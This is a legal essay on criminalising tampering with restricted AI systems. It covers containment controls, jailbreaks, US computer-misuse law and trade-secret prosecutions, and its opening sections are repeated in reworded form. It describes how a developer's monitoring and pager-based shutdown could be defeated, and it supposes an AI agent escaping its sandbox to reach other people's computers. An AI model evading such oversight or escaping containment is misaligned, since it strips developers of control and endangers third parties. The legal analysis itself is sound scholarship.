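# Criminalising unauthorised tampering with restricted AI systems: computer-misuse law and the design of a specific offence

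## What tampering with a restricted AI system means, and how a criminal offence is built

A restricted AI system is one whose developer or operator limits who can reach it, what it can reach and what it may do. Tampering means removing, disabling, altering or bypassing one of those limits. Many countries already have computer-misuse laws, which criminalise unauthorised access to computers and unauthorised interference with them. Much tampering looks like ordinary hacking, but some doesn't, because the person may own the computer, hold every password or only type questions into a chatbot. The subject became a practical concern in 2026, when a security test at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, spread to the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. In the same year, Italy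 wrote Article 437-bis, an offence of altering high-risk AI systems.

"AI system" is a broad term. The Council of Europe's convention on AI defines it as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2024) recommends that criminal law borrow this definition. The definition would cover a spam filter, but the word "restricted" narrows the range of systems.

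### How developers restrict an AI system

A trained model is physically a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which the developer's computers calculate during training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes the weights as encoding the core intelligence of the AI. Anyone with a copy can run and change the model without the developer's controls, so many developers restrict access to the file. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes one developer explaining that outside parties reach its most capable models through an API, a connection that carries requests in and answers out while the weights stay under the developer's control. The file is hard to protect. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *Picking AI's Brain* that the RAND study found 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and sorted them into nine categories, one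 of which is the compromise of existing credentials. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, and the owner may never notice.

Besides locking the weights to keep people away from the model, developers can use controls that limit what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes in unusual detail the ones the company used in August 2026. Code written by a model runs in a "sandbox", a sealed-off environment meant to contain mistakes and attacks. Network controls cut the riskier work off from the internet, and OpenAI's engineers designed them so that a single breach should not be enough to open a way out.

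OpenAI adds monitoring to the isolation. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did with its tools and its available reasoning. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The shutdown control is thus partly a rule about what employees must do, and an employee could defeat it by ignoring the pager. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which gives a hurried engineer a non-malicious reason to switch it off.

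All of these are containment measures, meaning technical or organisational controls that keep an AI system, its weights or its actions within set limits. A safeguard is a control on what a model will output or do for its users. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and add filters that block forbidden questions before they reach the model or forbidden answers before they reach the user. This usage is not standard, and OpenAI calls monitoring, alignment and security measures alike "safeguards". The distinction is useful for criminal law because someone who defeats a containment measure has typically got into the developer's own infrastructure or already works inside it, while someone who gets round a safeguard may be a paying customer using the service in the ordinary way. Input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent is usually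 called a jailbreak.

The distinction is not perfectly clear, because a model's trained refusal to attack other computers limits what it will do for a user and, indirectly, what it can reach. If the developer publishes the weights for download, the sandbox, monitoring and filters remain on the developer's machines, and the downloaded file contains only the restrictions trained into the weights. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, similarly distinguishes misuse on a hosted platform, which the operator can monitor, from misuse of a downloaded model, which it cannot.

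Developers often change these controls themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after a long-running model took unwanted actions, the company paused internal access to it, built new monitoring, and then restored limited access. Each step altered a restriction on an AI system, but nobody would call any of them tampering that deserves punishment. An offence that covered every change to a containment measure would criminalise the people whose job is to maintain such measures. Whether a change is criminal tampering therefore depends almost entirely on whether the person had permission to make it and what they knew about that permission.

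### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide a criminal offence into elements, and the prosecution must prove each one. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many American states have drawn on, lists three elements (conduct, attendant circumstances and result) and attaches a mental element to them.

Conduct is what a person does or, exceptionally, fails to do. Under the code, a person can be liable for an omission if the offence expressly covers it or if another law imposes a duty to act. If an engineer ignores a pager, a lawyer would first look for a legal duty to answer it, and an employer's expectation may not be enough.

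Circumstances are facts that must be true at the time of the act, such as that the car is on a road or that the property belongs to someone else. For tampering, the most important circumstance is that the person lacks authorisation, meaning the permission that makes access or a change lawful. Statutes differ on who can give authorisation and how far it extends. A person may be allowed to enter a system but not to change it, or to change it for one purpose only.

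The mental element is the state of mind that the offence requires. Suppose an administrator turns off the monitoring on a running model, and the model then escapes onto the internet. Under the code's definitions, he caused the escape purposely if that was his conscious object. He caused it knowingly if he had some other aim but was aware that the escape was practically certain. He was reckless if he saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it and went ahead, and negligent if he never saw the risk but should have. Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so an ordinary lapse of attention is not a crime. If an offence does not specify a mental element, the minimum is recklessness.

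The mental element applies separately to each of the other elements. The administrator meant to flip the switch, but he may have wrongly believed that his manager had approved it. If the offence requires him to know he lacks permission, that mistake defeats the charge. If recklessness is enough, he avoids liability only if he did not consciously run the risk of being wrong. He cannot escape liability by refusing to ask, since the code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the opposite. A colleague who knew she had no approval, but thought that acting without it was a disciplinary matter and not a crime, would generally have no defence, because her mistake was about the criminal law itself.

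A defence lets a person escape conviction even though the other elements of the offence are met. Drafters can write defences into the definition of the offence, with words such as "without lawful excuse", or set them out separately. The choice can affect who has to prove what. The *Model Penal Code*, for instance, provides a defence for someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong, and it makes the defendant prove it. A security researcher who breaks a safeguard to report the weakness is much better protected if the definition of the offence excludes her conduct than if she has to prove a defence.

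### Offences of conduct, result and danger

Offences also differ in what has to happen before the crime is complete. English law has a convenient set of examples involving cars.

A person who tampers with the brake of a car on a road "without lawful authority or reasonable cause" commits an offence under section 25 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. This is a conduct offence, so the prosecution need not show that the brake failed, that anyone drove the car, or that anyone was at risk.

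Scratching the same car with a key is a result offence. Section 1 of the *Criminal Damage Act 1971* applies to a person who destroys or damages another's property, intending to do so or being reckless about it. If the key leaves no mark, the completed offence is missing. (The section has a second limb, for damage done with the intention of endangering life or with recklessness about it. That limb extends to a person's own property, a reminder that owning a thing does not always entitle one to do as one likes with it.)

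An endangerment offence sits between the two. It is complete once the conduct creates a danger, whether or not harm follows. Section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence to intentionally interfere with a vehicle, without authority or reasonable cause, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The LCCSA's note *R v Caroline Meeking (2012)* summarises a case in which the English Court of Appeal held that a passenger who pulls the handbrake of a moving car commits this offence. That case was about manslaughter, but the passenger would have committed the section 22A offence even if nobody had been hurt.

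The test of danger in section 22A is what a reasonable person would have seen, taking into account anything extra that the accused knew. The Irish offence of *Endangering traffic*, in the Irish Statute Book, covers much the same conduct but requires the accused to be aware that injury or damage may result, or to be reckless about it. A passenger who grabs the handbrake without thinking could therefore be guilty in England but not in Ireland.

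Carried over to AI, the choice looks like this. A conduct offence of switching off a model's monitoring would be complete at the switch, which makes it easy to prove and lets the police act early, but it would also catch the engineer who turned it off for ten minutes while the model sat idle. A result offence would leave her alone. It would also have nothing to offer until the weights were gone or somebody else's systems were down. Endangerment seems the natural compromise, and I suspect most drafters would reach for it first, 

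## What tampering with a restricted AI system means, and how a criminal offence is built

A restricted AI system is one whose developer or operator limits who can access it, what it can access and what it may do. To tamper with it is to remove, disable, alter or bypass one of those limits. Many countries already have computer-misuse law, which makes it a crime to access or interfere with computers without authorisation. Much tampering resembles ordinary hacking, but sometimes the person owns the computer, holds every password or only types questions into a chatbot. The subject stopped being hypothetical in 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) recounts how a security test at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, spread into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the same year, Italy wrote Article 437-bis,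 an offence of altering high-risk AI systems.

The term "AI system" is broad. The Council of Europe's convention on AI applies it to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), in their *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, suggest that criminal law borrow this definition. It would include a spam filter, but the word "restricted" narrows the range of systems covered.

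### How developers restrict an AI system

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights, which the developer's computers calculate during training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as encoding the core intelligence of the AI. Anyone with a copy can run and change the model without the developer's controls, so many developers restrict access to the file. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes one developer's explanation that outside parties use its most capable models through an API, a connection that carries requests in and answers out while the weights stay under the developer's control. The weights are hard to protect. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Picking AI's Brain*, notes that RAND found 38 ways of attacking them and sorted these into nine categories, one of which is the compromise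 of existing credentials. As SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, and the owner may never notice.

Besides locking the weights to keep people away from the model, developers can use controls that limit what the model itself can reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these controls in detail as they stood in August 2026. Code that a model writes runs in a "sandbox", a sealed-off environment meant to contain mistakes and attacks. Network controls cut the riskier work off from the internet, and OpenAI's engineers designed them so that one breach should not by itself open a way out.

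OpenAI monitors the model as well as isolating it. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and available reasoning. If a breach of a critical boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The shutdown control is therefore partly a rule for employees, and an employee could defeat it by ignoring the pager. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which gives a hurried engineer a non-malicious reason to switch it off.

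All of these are containment measures: technical or organisational controls that keep an AI system, its weights or its actions within set limits. A safeguard is a control on what a model will output or do for its users. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and add filters that block forbidden questions before they reach the model or forbidden answers before they reach the user. This usage is not standard, and OpenAI applies the word "safeguards" to monitoring, alignment and security measures alike. The distinction is useful for criminal law because the two kinds of control are usually defeated by different people. Someone who defeats a containment measure has typically got into the developer's own infrastructure or already works inside it, while someone who gets round a safeguard may be a paying customer using the service through its normal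 interface. Input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent is usually called a jailbreak.

Limits on what a model will do and limits on what it can reach overlap somewhat. A model trained to refuse to attack other computers is limited in what it will do for a user and, indirectly, in what it can reach. If the developer publishes the weights for download, the sandbox, monitoring and filters stay behind on the developer's machines, and only the restrictions trained into the weights are sure to travel with the file. *Generative AI and criminal law* (Panattoni, 2025) makes the same distinction from the operator's side, noting that the operator can monitor misuse on a hosted platform but not misuse of a downloaded model.

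Developers often change these controls themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after a long-running model took unwanted actions, the company paused internal access to it, added new monitoring, and then restored limited access. Each step changed a restriction on an AI system, but none was tampering that deserves punishment. An offence that covered every change to a containment measure would criminalise the people whose job is to maintain those measures. Whether a change is criminal should therefore depend mostly on whether the person had permission, and on what they knew about that permission.

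### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide a criminal offence into elements, and the prosecution must prove each one. The *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 American Law Institute template that many American states have drawn on, lists conduct, attendant circumstances and result as elements, and attaches a mental element to them.

Conduct is what a person does or, in exceptional cases, fails to do. Under the code, an omission can lead to liability if the offence expressly covers it or if another law imposes a duty to act. In the case of the engineer who ignores the pager, a lawyer would first look for a legal duty to answer it, and an employer's expectation may not be enough.

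Circumstances are facts that must be true at the time of the act, such as that the car is on a road or that the property belongs to someone else. For tampering, the most important circumstance is the lack of authorisation, which is the permission that makes access or a change lawful. Statutes differ on who can give authorisation and how far it extends. A person may be allowed to enter a system but not to change it, or to change it for only one purpose.

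The mental element is the state of mind that the offence requires. Suppose an administrator turns off the monitoring on a running model, and the model escapes onto the internet. Under the code's definitions, he caused the escape purposely if it was his conscious object. He caused it knowingly if he had another aim but was aware that the escape was practically certain. He was reckless if he saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it and went ahead, and negligent if he did not see the risk but should have. Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so an ordinary lapse of attention is not a crime. If an offence does not specify a mental element, recklessness is the minimum.

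The mental element applies to each of the other elements separately. The administrator may have meant to flip the switch but wrongly believed that his manager had approved it. If the offence requires him to know that he lacks permission, his mistake defeats the charge. If recklessness is enough, the mistake protects him only if he did not consciously run the risk of being wrong. Refusing to ask would not protect him either, because the code treats someone who is aware of a high probability that he lacks permission as knowing it, unless he actually believes he has permission. A colleague who knew she had no approval but thought this was a disciplinary matter rather than a crime could not usually rely on that mistake, because ignorance of the criminal law is generally no defence.

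An offence may also have defences, which are reasons a person escapes conviction even though the rest of the definition fits. Drafters can write them into the definition, with words such as "without lawful excuse", or set them out separately. The choice can affect who has to prove what. For example, the *Model Penal Code* has a defence for someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong, and the defendant must prove it. A security researcher who breaks a safeguard in order to report the weakness is much better protected by a definition that excludes her than by a defence she must prove.

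### Offences of conduct, result and danger

Offences also differ in what has to happen before the crime is complete. English law has a convenient set of examples involving cars.

A person who tampers with the brake of a car on a road "without lawful authority or reasonable cause" commits an offence under section 25 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. This is a conduct offence, so the prosecution need not show that the brake failed, that anyone drove the car, or that anyone was at risk.

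Scratching the same car with a key is a result offence. Section 1 of the *Criminal Damage Act 1971* applies to a person who destroys or damages another's property, intending to do so or being reckless about it. If the key leaves no mark, the completed offence is missing. (The section has a second limb, for damage done with the intention of endangering life or with recklessness about it. That limb extends to a person's own property, a reminder that owning a thing does not always entitle one to do as one likes with it.)

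An endangerment offence is complete once the conduct creates a danger, whether or not harm follows. Section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence to intentionally interfere with a vehicle, without authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The LCCSA's note *R v Caroline Meeking (2012)* summarises a 2012 case in which the English Court of Appeal held that a passenger who pulls the handbrake of a moving car commits this offence. The case concerned manslaughter, but a passenger who did the same and hurt nobody would still fall under section 22A.

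The test of danger in section 22A is whether a reasonable person, who also knew anything extra that the accused knew, would have seen the danger. The offence of *Endangering traffic* in the Irish Statute Book covers much the same conduct but requires that the person be aware that injury or damage may result, or be reckless about it. A passenger who pulls the handbrake on purpose and never thinks of the danger could be guilty in England but not in Ireland.

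If switching off a model's monitoring were a conduct offence, the offence would be complete as soon as the monitoring was off. That would make it easy to prove and let the police act early, but it would also catch an engineer who turned the monitoring off for ten minutes while the model sat idle. A result offence would not catch her, though it would not apply until the weights had been taken or someone else's systems were down. An endangerment offence would fall between the two, but the drafter would have to define the danger, which is less obvious with a model than with a handbrake. If a model ran unmonitored for a night and did nothing unusual, two experts might well disagree on whether anyone was in danger.

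Risk is hard to define outside AI too. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that the conventional view of risk as a probability of harm cannot account for most endangerment offences. Panattoni has a more political worry, that the wish for reassurance against new risks contributes to a general expansion of punishment. She is writing about unintended harms, so her point has less force against someone who disabled a control on purpose, but it becomes stronger again if a legislature makes negligence enough for the offence.

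### Five test situations

Laws that differ this much are easiest to compare on fixed facts.

- The intruder logs in to a developer's systems with credentials stolen from an employee and copies the weights of an unreleased model. She never had permission to be there, and the developer's own copy stays where it was.
- The insider is an administrator whose job gives him full rights over a test environment. One night, without approval, he switches off the monitoring and opens a network connection that the developer had blocked.
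- The user has an ordinary account with a hosted chatbot. Through conversation alone she gets the model past its safeguards, and it produces something that it should have refused.
- The modifier downloads weights that a developer has published for anyone to take. On his own computer he changes them so that the model no longer refuses.
- The unaided agent is an AI system that leaves its isolated test environment in the course of a task and reaches other people's computers. No human told it to leave or meant it to.

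The situations deliberately leave motive open. The user may be a fraudster or a safety researcher, and the insider may want to sell the model or just finish a job before morning. The situations do specify whose machine is involved and what permission the person has. The intruder and the insider both defeat containment measures on the developer's machines, but the insider was authorised to be logged in. The user and the modifier both get rid of refusals, but the user does so on someone else's computer without changing the model, while the modifier permanently changes the model on his own computer.

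When an AI agent gets around its restrictions without human help, there may be no human tamperer. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez observe that criminal law is generally tailored to the conduct and intentions of humans, acting for themselves or for a company, and that an AI system is not suited to punishment. They don't accept that the system's unpredictability excuses the people around it, just as a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable. But that manager opened the cage, whereas the agent got out by itself, so a lawyer has to look for a person whose act or omission fits the wording of an offence.

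Those words matter because, under the principle of legality, no one may be convicted of something that was not an offence when they did it. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez take this principle from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A court that finds the insider's or the modifier's conduct alarming therefore cannot make it criminal after the fact. Which of the five are already crimes, and what would a specific offence have to include?

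## The United States: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

American federal law deals well with intruders but poorly with insiders. The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Congress passed its first computer-crime statute in 1984 and the CFAA in 1986, after a series of widely publicised hackings. Ordinary theft and trespass laws had proved poorly suited to people who take information without depriving the owner of it. The important offences for tampering are those that cover gaining access to a computer and damaging one.

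### Access, damage and the penalties for each

The access offence in section 1030(a)(2) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Apart from some bank, government and voting machines, a protected computer is any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, whether or not it has a password. The Supreme Court noted in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that this includes at least every computer that connects to the internet. A test environment that an AI developer has deliberately cut off from the internet would probably still qualify, since the developer uses it to build a commercial product, but a defence lawyer could contest the point.

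Section 1030(a)(5) contains three damage offences. Paragraph (A) applies to a person who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Paragraphs (B) and (C) both require intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Paragraph (B) also requires that the person recklessly cause damage, while (C) requires only that the access cause damage and loss, even if the person was not reckless.

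"Damage" means any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. The definition omits confidentiality, so copying a file without altering it is hard to describe as damage. "Loss" means the victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, along with revenue lost while a service is down.

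| Offence | Must the access be unauthorised? | Mental element for the damage | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Yes, or in excess of authorisation | No damage needed | 1 year; 5 years if done for financial gain or to further another crime or tort, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | No | Intention | 1 year; 10 years if a listed harm results; more for serious injury or death |
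| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Yes | Recklessness | 1 year; 5 years if a listed harm results |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Yes | None | 1 year |

The listed harms include loss of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, damage to ten or more protected computers within a year, and "a threat to public health or safety". Such a threat resembles the danger in an endangerment offence, but it only raises the maximum sentence once the prosecution has proved damage. Someone who made a model dangerous without damaging a computer would therefore not be liable on this ground.

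### Van Buren and the closed gate

Whether the insider "exceeds authorized access" depends mostly on *Van Buren*. In an FBI sting, a local man offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to search for a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid credentials, though he knew from his training that department policy forbade personal use. A jury convicted him under section 1030(a)(2), and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

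The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Under the statutory definition, a person exceeds authorised access by entering a computer with authorisation and then obtaining or altering information that he is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The government argued that an employee loses this entitlement whenever he breaks an express limit on how or why he may use the information. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, held that "so" refers to the use of the computer, which means the information must be off-limits to that person on that computer. An employee with access to Folder Y but not Folder X commits an offence by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y for a forbidden purpose. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it.

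The majority also relied on the statute's history, because the 1984 version had expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorised purposes and Congress later removed those words. It added that the government's reading could make it a crime to break a computer-use policy, so an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal. The dissenters argued from property law, under which permission to use someone else's property usually depends on the circumstances. Barrett replied that Congress had passed the CFAA partly because older law had failed to cover computer crime.

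In footnote 8, the majority declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. Orin Kerr, the law professor whose brief that footnote cites, observed in Lawfare that footnote 9 seems to make authentication the test, even though footnote 8 leaves the question open. The EFF, a digital-rights group, thinks most of the opinion points towards a technical test, and mentions Kerr's suggestion that footnote 8 may have been necessary to hold six justices together. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* raises the possibility that policies could bind employees, who agree to them, while outsiders would be liable only for crossing a technical barrier. That would be the worst outcome for insiders. The question also matters for jailbreaks, because chatbot providers limit their users partly through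 terms of service.

If the insider's employer gives its administrators full technical control and relies on a written rule against switching off monitoring without approval, all the gates are up, and he has broken only a rule about what to do inside them. If the software itself will not open the network settings until a second person approves, and he gets round that check, he has passed a closed gate. Employees of two developers with the same written rule could therefore be in different positions under criminal law.

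Accessing a part of a system that is off limits may not be enough for a conviction under section 1030(a)(2), because the person must also obtain information. The definition of exceeding authorised access mentions altering information, but the offence itself does not. An administrator who only changes a setting might obtain no information and so fall outside the offence.

An outsider cannot bypass access restrictions that the owner never imposed. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping publicly available data is not access without authorisation. The same reasoning should protect someone who downloads model weights that a developer has published for anyone to take. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute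 ended with a consent judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

### Is switching off a monitor "damage without authorization"?

Prosecutors who cannot show unauthorised access can charge the intentional-damage offence instead. The closest precedent is *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an opinion by Judge Gregg Costa of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

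Michael Thomas managed information technology at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company, and had full access to its systems. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend sabotaging it. He deleted 625 files of backup history and stopped future backups, forwarded executives' emails to himself, and changed a setting that would later lock out employees who worked remotely. He also entered false contact details in the company's pager system so that colleagues would not get automatic alerts about faults. The company spent more than $130,000 repairing the damage.

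Thomas's job routinely involved deleting data and taking systems offline, which impaired their availability. He argued that damage was therefore part of his job, and that no damage he caused as an employee could be unauthorised. Costa rejected this argument because "without authorization" describes how a person got in for the access offences, but describes the damage itself for the intentional-damage offence. The prosecution therefore has to show that the person had no permission for that particular act of damage. Kerr had anticipated almost the same case in a 2003 article, which described a programmer who deletes his employer's files in revenge. The programmer has accessed nothing without authorisation but could still face the damage charge.

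ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups. The prosecution relied partly on a witness who, according to the Justice Department's *Lewisville, Texas Systems Administrator Convicted*, explained that no one had permission to delete or impair data valuable to the company. For employees with broad powers, Costa used the "expected norms of intended use" test from Jones's opinion in *United States v. Phillips* (2007). He concluded that no reasonable employee could have thought he was allowed to stop the backups or falsify the alert system, and the court upheld the conviction. Thomas was sentenced to the four months he had already spent in custody, three years of supervised release and restitution of $131,391.

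The damage offence suits the insider's case much better than the access offence does. Full access rights are no defence, and the prosecution does not need a written policy. Thomas also interfered with the pager system, much as the insider switched off monitoring. *Van Buren*, decided four years later, concerned access, so it appears to leave Costa's reading of the damage offence intact.

The precedent leaves open whether a system must suffer harm before a change to it counts as damage. Thomas challenged only the finding that he lacked authorisation. The government conceded that some routine IT work counts as damage, and Costa assumed a broad meaning of the word without deciding this question. He noted that some courts require a negative effect. One looked for "some diminution" in completeness or usability. Another asked whether the system no longer operates as it did and has "an unwanted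 characteristic". The court did not have to decide whether the pager tampering alone would have been damage.

Under the broad meaning of damage, the insider has caused damage because the monitor is a program and he made it unavailable by switching it off. His case is harder to judge under the narrower meaning. A night without monitoring leaves a gap in the developer's records, which might count as a loss of completeness, although a defence lawyer would reply that he impaired no existing record. Opening the blocked network connection breaks nothing and lets the test environment do more than before, so the prosecution would have to argue that a way out of a sealed system is an unwanted characteristic. That argument is reasonable, because the environment is meant to be isolated, but *Thomas* does not establish it.

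The meaning of "damage" also affects the mental element, because the prosecution must prove that the defendant caused the damage intentionally. If switching off a program is damage, an administrator who meant to switch it off meant to cause damage, even if he only wanted to finish a job before morning. But if damage requires harm, an administrator who was merely in a hurry should be acquitted, because he did not intend harm. A 1996 Senate report, which Costa cites, refers to "malicious insiders", which helps the defence a little, but the offence itself does not mention malice.

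Thomas's behaviour also made it easy to prove that he had no permission. He told the FBI that he wanted to make the job harder for his replacement, he resigned as soon as he had finished, and he later fled to Brazil. An AI developer's engineers might switch monitoring off quite often, to repair it or to save computing power. If their managers tolerate this, an insider who does the same can plausibly claim to have followed workplace norms. Federal courts in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, could follow *Thomas*, but decisions of the Fifth Circuit do not bind them.

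### Who accesses a system when an AI tool is used

Someone may tamper with a restricted system through an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on a computer with some independence. A court then has to decide who accessed the system. The Ninth Circuit considered this question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case about the same access provisions.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant. As Ropes & Gray describe it, a user might ask the assistant to find a product on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store, and Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in a way that would have let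 Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 barring Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have voluntarily given that party their credentials.

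The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read this as referring to a person. In their view, the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, and the user accessed Amazon's site because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Ropes & Gray add that the court worried that ordinary users could face criminal liability for browsing with AI assistance.

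The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether the result would differ under another design, such as one in which the company's own servers contact the site. They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim.

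Even so, the reasoning should help prosecutors when a person directs an agent to break into a developer's network. If the agent is a tool, the person who directs it has accessed the network and cannot shift responsibility to the software. The reasoning helps much less when nobody directed the agent, because the prosecution must still prove that a person intended the access.

### Copied weights and trade-secret law

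The CFAA has a gap for employees who copy weights they were entitled to open, because the access offence does not apply to them and the damage offences are a poor fit for copying. Trade-secret law covers much of this gap. A trade secret is, broadly, information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Weights behind access controls would normally qualify unless the developer has also published them for download.

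Two federal offences protect trade secrets. For theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of Title 18, the defendant must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must intend or know that the offence will injure the owner. For economic espionage, under section 1831, the defendant must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one. The maximum prison terms are ten years for theft and fifteen for espionage (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

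Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with both. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, more than 1,000 of them according to the later indictment. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, so the case concerned the means of training a model, not its weights. It is still a useful comparison because Ding's job gave him access to confidential information, so an access charge might well have failed after *Van Buren*.

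Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes the defence lawyer's argument that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The jury nevertheless convicted him on 29 January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria set aside all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that the offence requires neither a foreign government's involvement in the theft nor an actual disclosure to it, as PYMNTS reported, but the prosecution still had to prove what Ding knew or intended when he took the files. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's order, which concerned Ding's state of mind between May 2022 and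 April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for recruiting technology talent later in 2023. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) concludes that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of this intention.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit, he thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives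 $2,500. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported on 19 October that Ding was appealing and that the State Department had sanctioned his business network.

An employee who copies weights can therefore be guilty of theft even if he was authorised to open the file and never passes it on. But trade-secret law protects the owner's economic interest, so someone who leaks a model because she thinks AI should be free could argue that she did not intend anyone to profit. The law does not apply to an insider who disables a monitor and takes nothing.

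### The intruder and the insider

The intruder, who logs in with an employee's stolen credentials and copies unreleased weights, commits the access offence on any likely reading of *Van Buren*. The password works, but only the employee has permission to use it. The weights of a leading model are almost certainly worth more than $5,000, so the maximum sentence is five years. If she intends to use the weights commercially or sell them, she could also face up to ten years for theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage would require proof about a foreign government, and Ding's case suggests how hard that can be to obtain.

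None of these maximum sentences depends on how dangerous the model is. A person who steals the weights of a model capable of attacking a power grid faces the same maximum for the access offence as one who steals an equally valuable sales forecast. Section 1030(a)(1) creates a more serious offence, with a maximum of ten years, for information that the government has determined needs protection for reasons of national defence or foreign relations. A private company's weights would not ordinarily be covered without such a determination.

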